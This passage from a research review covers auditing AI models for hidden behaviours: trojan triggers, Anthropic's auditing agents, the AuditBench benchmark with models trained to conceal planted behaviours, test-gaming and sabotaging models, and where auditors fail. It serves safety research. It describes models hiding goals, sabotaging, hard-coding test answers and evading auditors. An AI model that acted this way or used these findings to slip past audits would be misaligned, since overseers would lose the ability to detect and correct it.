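An ordinary test set contains no photographs with the emoji pasted in, so the researchers tried nine feature synthesis tools. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the last group saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

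No single tool led to correct answers more than half the time on average. The group that saw all the images did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools generally helped people recognise the textures. One of the better tools used synthesised images only to guide a search for natural pictures that produced similar activations.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. Even on photographs that contained the trigger, most of the tools struggled to mark it better than a simple program that outlines edges. Selecting the right input may therefore not be enough if the auditor has to find a small detail in it.

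The test was easier than a real audit in several ways. Participants only had to recognise the trigger, whereas an auditor has to think of it. The synthesis tools were also given the wrong answer to aim for. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to create unusually strong links, so real faults may be much harder to find.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

A language model agent can audit the same test model many times, starting afresh each time, whereas a person can audit it only once because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested an investigator agent on the model from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which has a hidden goal that three of four human teams had found. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13% of runs, and it often stuck to an early hypothesis.

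The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). But the combining agent also has to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones. Auditors could similarly give several readers separate lists of inputs, so that one person's early guess doesn't determine what everybody reads.

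Access to the training data mattered a lot. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were key to success. However, the researchers developed the agent on the same model they tested it on, so the success rates may be too high.

Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and discovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The agent also produced many possibly worrying transcripts, and a person still had to choose which ones to read.

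### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench*, published in February 2026, covers 14 behaviours instead of one hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in total. They trained two of the copies on 3,000 chats that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

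Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when asked, models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on chats did so on 9%. They therefore trained every model further to conceal its behaviour. One version used only examples of successful concealment. The other also penalised confessions, and its models confessed less often.

The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten predictions, and a judge model counts the run as a success if any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each audited model in each of 13 conditions, for a total of 896 runs per condition.

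The scoring is lenient because nine of the agent's ten predictions can be wrong without penalty, while a real auditor would have to test all ten. There were enough runs to keep the standard error of each success rate below 2 percentage points. But that standard error applies only to these 14 behaviours, and the tools might rank differently on others.

### What helped the agent

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
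|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 ready-made conversations | 30.9% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| A tool that changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Petri held about 318 conversations with each model, and the ready-made summaries cover the 50 that an automated judge scored as most concerning and bizarre. With the summaries, the agent identified one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, the summaries reduced the agent's successes from 60 to 37.

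Varied prompts worked especially well on the models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. One tool had the audited model write messages as the user, and the model produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on chats.

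Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The tool with the highest overall success rate, 58.0%, had the model continue ordinary text outside the chat format. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. Since each combination of training data and concealment training accounts for a quarter of the models, the success rate on models trained on chats must have been about 31%. Continuing a text closely resembles training on documents, so the tool's high average partly reflects how the researchers planted the behaviours.

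Tools that use the network's internals helped mainly on the easiest models, those trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on chats with that weaker training, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger concealment training. The two best internal tools each beat plain chatting on 8 of 14 behaviours, but coin flips would do at least that well about 40% of the time. On the hardest models, trained on chats with the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

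The sparse autoencoder (SAE) tool helped little on any kind of model. Even for scepticism about AI regulation, where it led to success in 8 of 16 runs, two of the tools that generate varied prompts each led to success in 15. The SAE tool always took its features from the same generic prompts, so its low score doesn't show whether SAE features would help an auditor search a large pool of inputs.

### The tool-to-agent gap

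Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether the tool's output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. They offer three explanations.

In two thirds of the runs where agents had a tool for making the model continue ordinary text, they never used it. On models trained on documents, the automated version of this tool reliably revealed certain behaviours, but agents that had to write the texts themselves found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

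A noisy tool can also distract the agent. When one tool pushed models' activations towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time on these false leads. On the easiest models, this tool lowered the success rate by 11 points, and the ready-made summaries lowered it by 5.

Even with clear evidence, an agent may not think of the right hypothesis. Some *AuditBench* models cheat on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Other models become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

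Anyone who tests a selection method should record both whether the selected inputs contained the evidence and whether the auditor reached the right conclusion. If researchers record only the conclusion, they can't tell whether a low score comes from a bad selection or from an auditor who overlooked the evidence.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that planted behaviours can be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected natural behaviours with a program called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations, and a language model flags anything unexpected. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour appears after each one.

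For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it. Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2.

Karvonen and colleagues then showed another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including an SAE, did not improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools helped there because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can find it by looking for concepts that don't belong.

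A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. The tools mostly detected both this cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The connection appeared explicitly in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The experiment began with behaviours that CHIVE had already found, so it measured how well the tools explain a behaviour, not how well they help an auditor find one.

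How a behaviour is planted can also change the result. *The Model Organism Lottery* trained small models to show harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. It adjusted the training so that all versions of a behaviour were about equally strong. It then used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The oracles revealed the behaviour 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to show it, and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating one of those models. Among the directly trained models, the rate was only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the behaviour into the model's original training data. This way of planting a behaviour is probably closest to how one arises by accident, so tests on behaviours planted in other ways may overstate how well the oracles work.

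Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, because the training may damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a model that learned to answer a question about buying a car with a single "yes" or "no". It gives no reasons when asked, so an auditor can't learn anything by asking it to explain its answer. They also retested 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that a method that translates activations into words tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

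Wang and colleagues list *AuditBench* among the benchmarks that report only how strongly the models show the planted behaviour. But the corrected version of *AuditBench* also reports that three models it checked kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

That correction was needed because *AuditBench* also had a fault that nobody had planted. The researchers had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for other odd behaviour. It made only one reproducible finding, which was that some models invented a reply from the user after finishing their own. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. 11.2% of the examples in that training data had wrongly rewarded the model for writing the user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.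 Automatic transcript scanning can therefore find an unplanned fault, at least when the fault is this common.

Planting can bias a test in either direction, so a method's success rate on planted behaviours is not an estimate of how many natural ones it would find. The rate is more useful for comparing methods, provided the comparison covers several ways of planting.

### People and agents as auditors

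A person might use the tools in *AuditBench* differently than a small language model would. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, for example by losing track of a long investigation. A tool that doesn't help an agent might therefore still help a person, or vice versa.

Human and automated auditors are difficult to compare fairly. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the human auditors received two audits by Claude Opus 4.8 for each transcript, could run experiments, and got feedback after every assignment. The automated auditors wrote 396 reports on 22 transcripts without experiments or feedback, but some used newer models than were available to the human auditors. A difference in scores could come from any of these conditions.

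An agent's help can also change what a person contributes. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people audited AI systems both with and without AI agents. In the later stages, they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. If a person and an agent reach a correct hypothesis together, researchers need to know whether it came from the person or the agent.

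*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that background material could also affect what automated auditors elicited. It gave them the same instructions with either no extra material, a real codebase or the audited model's results on a published benchmark. A comparison of reading lists should therefore keep everything else the auditor sees the same.

### Isolating the choice of inputs

Few studies measure the effect of input choice separately from the rest of the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues came close by comparing the same prompting methods with and without another model writing the prompts. But that model wrote 20 or 100 prompts at a time, so the gain from using it may come from the number of prompts as well as their variety.

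*Pando* (2026) introduces a benchmark that isolates the effect of auditing tools. Each agent audits a model trained to follow a hidden decision rule, and every agent gets the same ten random inputs with the model's answers. Some agents also get a tool's output for those inputs, so any difference in scores comes from the tool. Researchers could test input selection by instead giving every agent the same tools and changing only the ten inputs.

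A small blind test at Anthropic provides more direct evidence about reading selected inputs. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one researcher two hours to judge five models. Three were the models Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and two were harmless. An auditing agent had already produced about 2,100 transcripts, a summary and scores for each, and an overall report.

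The overall report and the average scores exposed only one saboteur. The summaries of individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the agent left these cases out of its report. The cases also barely affected the averages, because all five models misbehaved in other ways. The researcher found the missing evidence by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts, and classified all five models correctly. Scores for bizarre behaviour were particularly useful. Even at a minute per transcript, a person could read only 120 of the 2,100 transcripts in two hours, or about 6%.

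This is good evidence that an auditor should read the top-ranked transcripts and not rely on averages. But the test involved only one person, who also works on Anthropic's real audits, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't have anyone read a random selection of transcripts, so the test doesn't show how much the ranking helped.

A study that measured this would need many more trials. If auditors succeed 35% of the time with random inputs and 50% with selected ones, researchers need about 170 independent trials with each kind of input to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per trial, each kind would take 85 hours of reading, and each person can audit a given test model only once. Using agents as auditors makes such a study practical, but its results would apply to people only if people and agents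 benefit from the same inputs.
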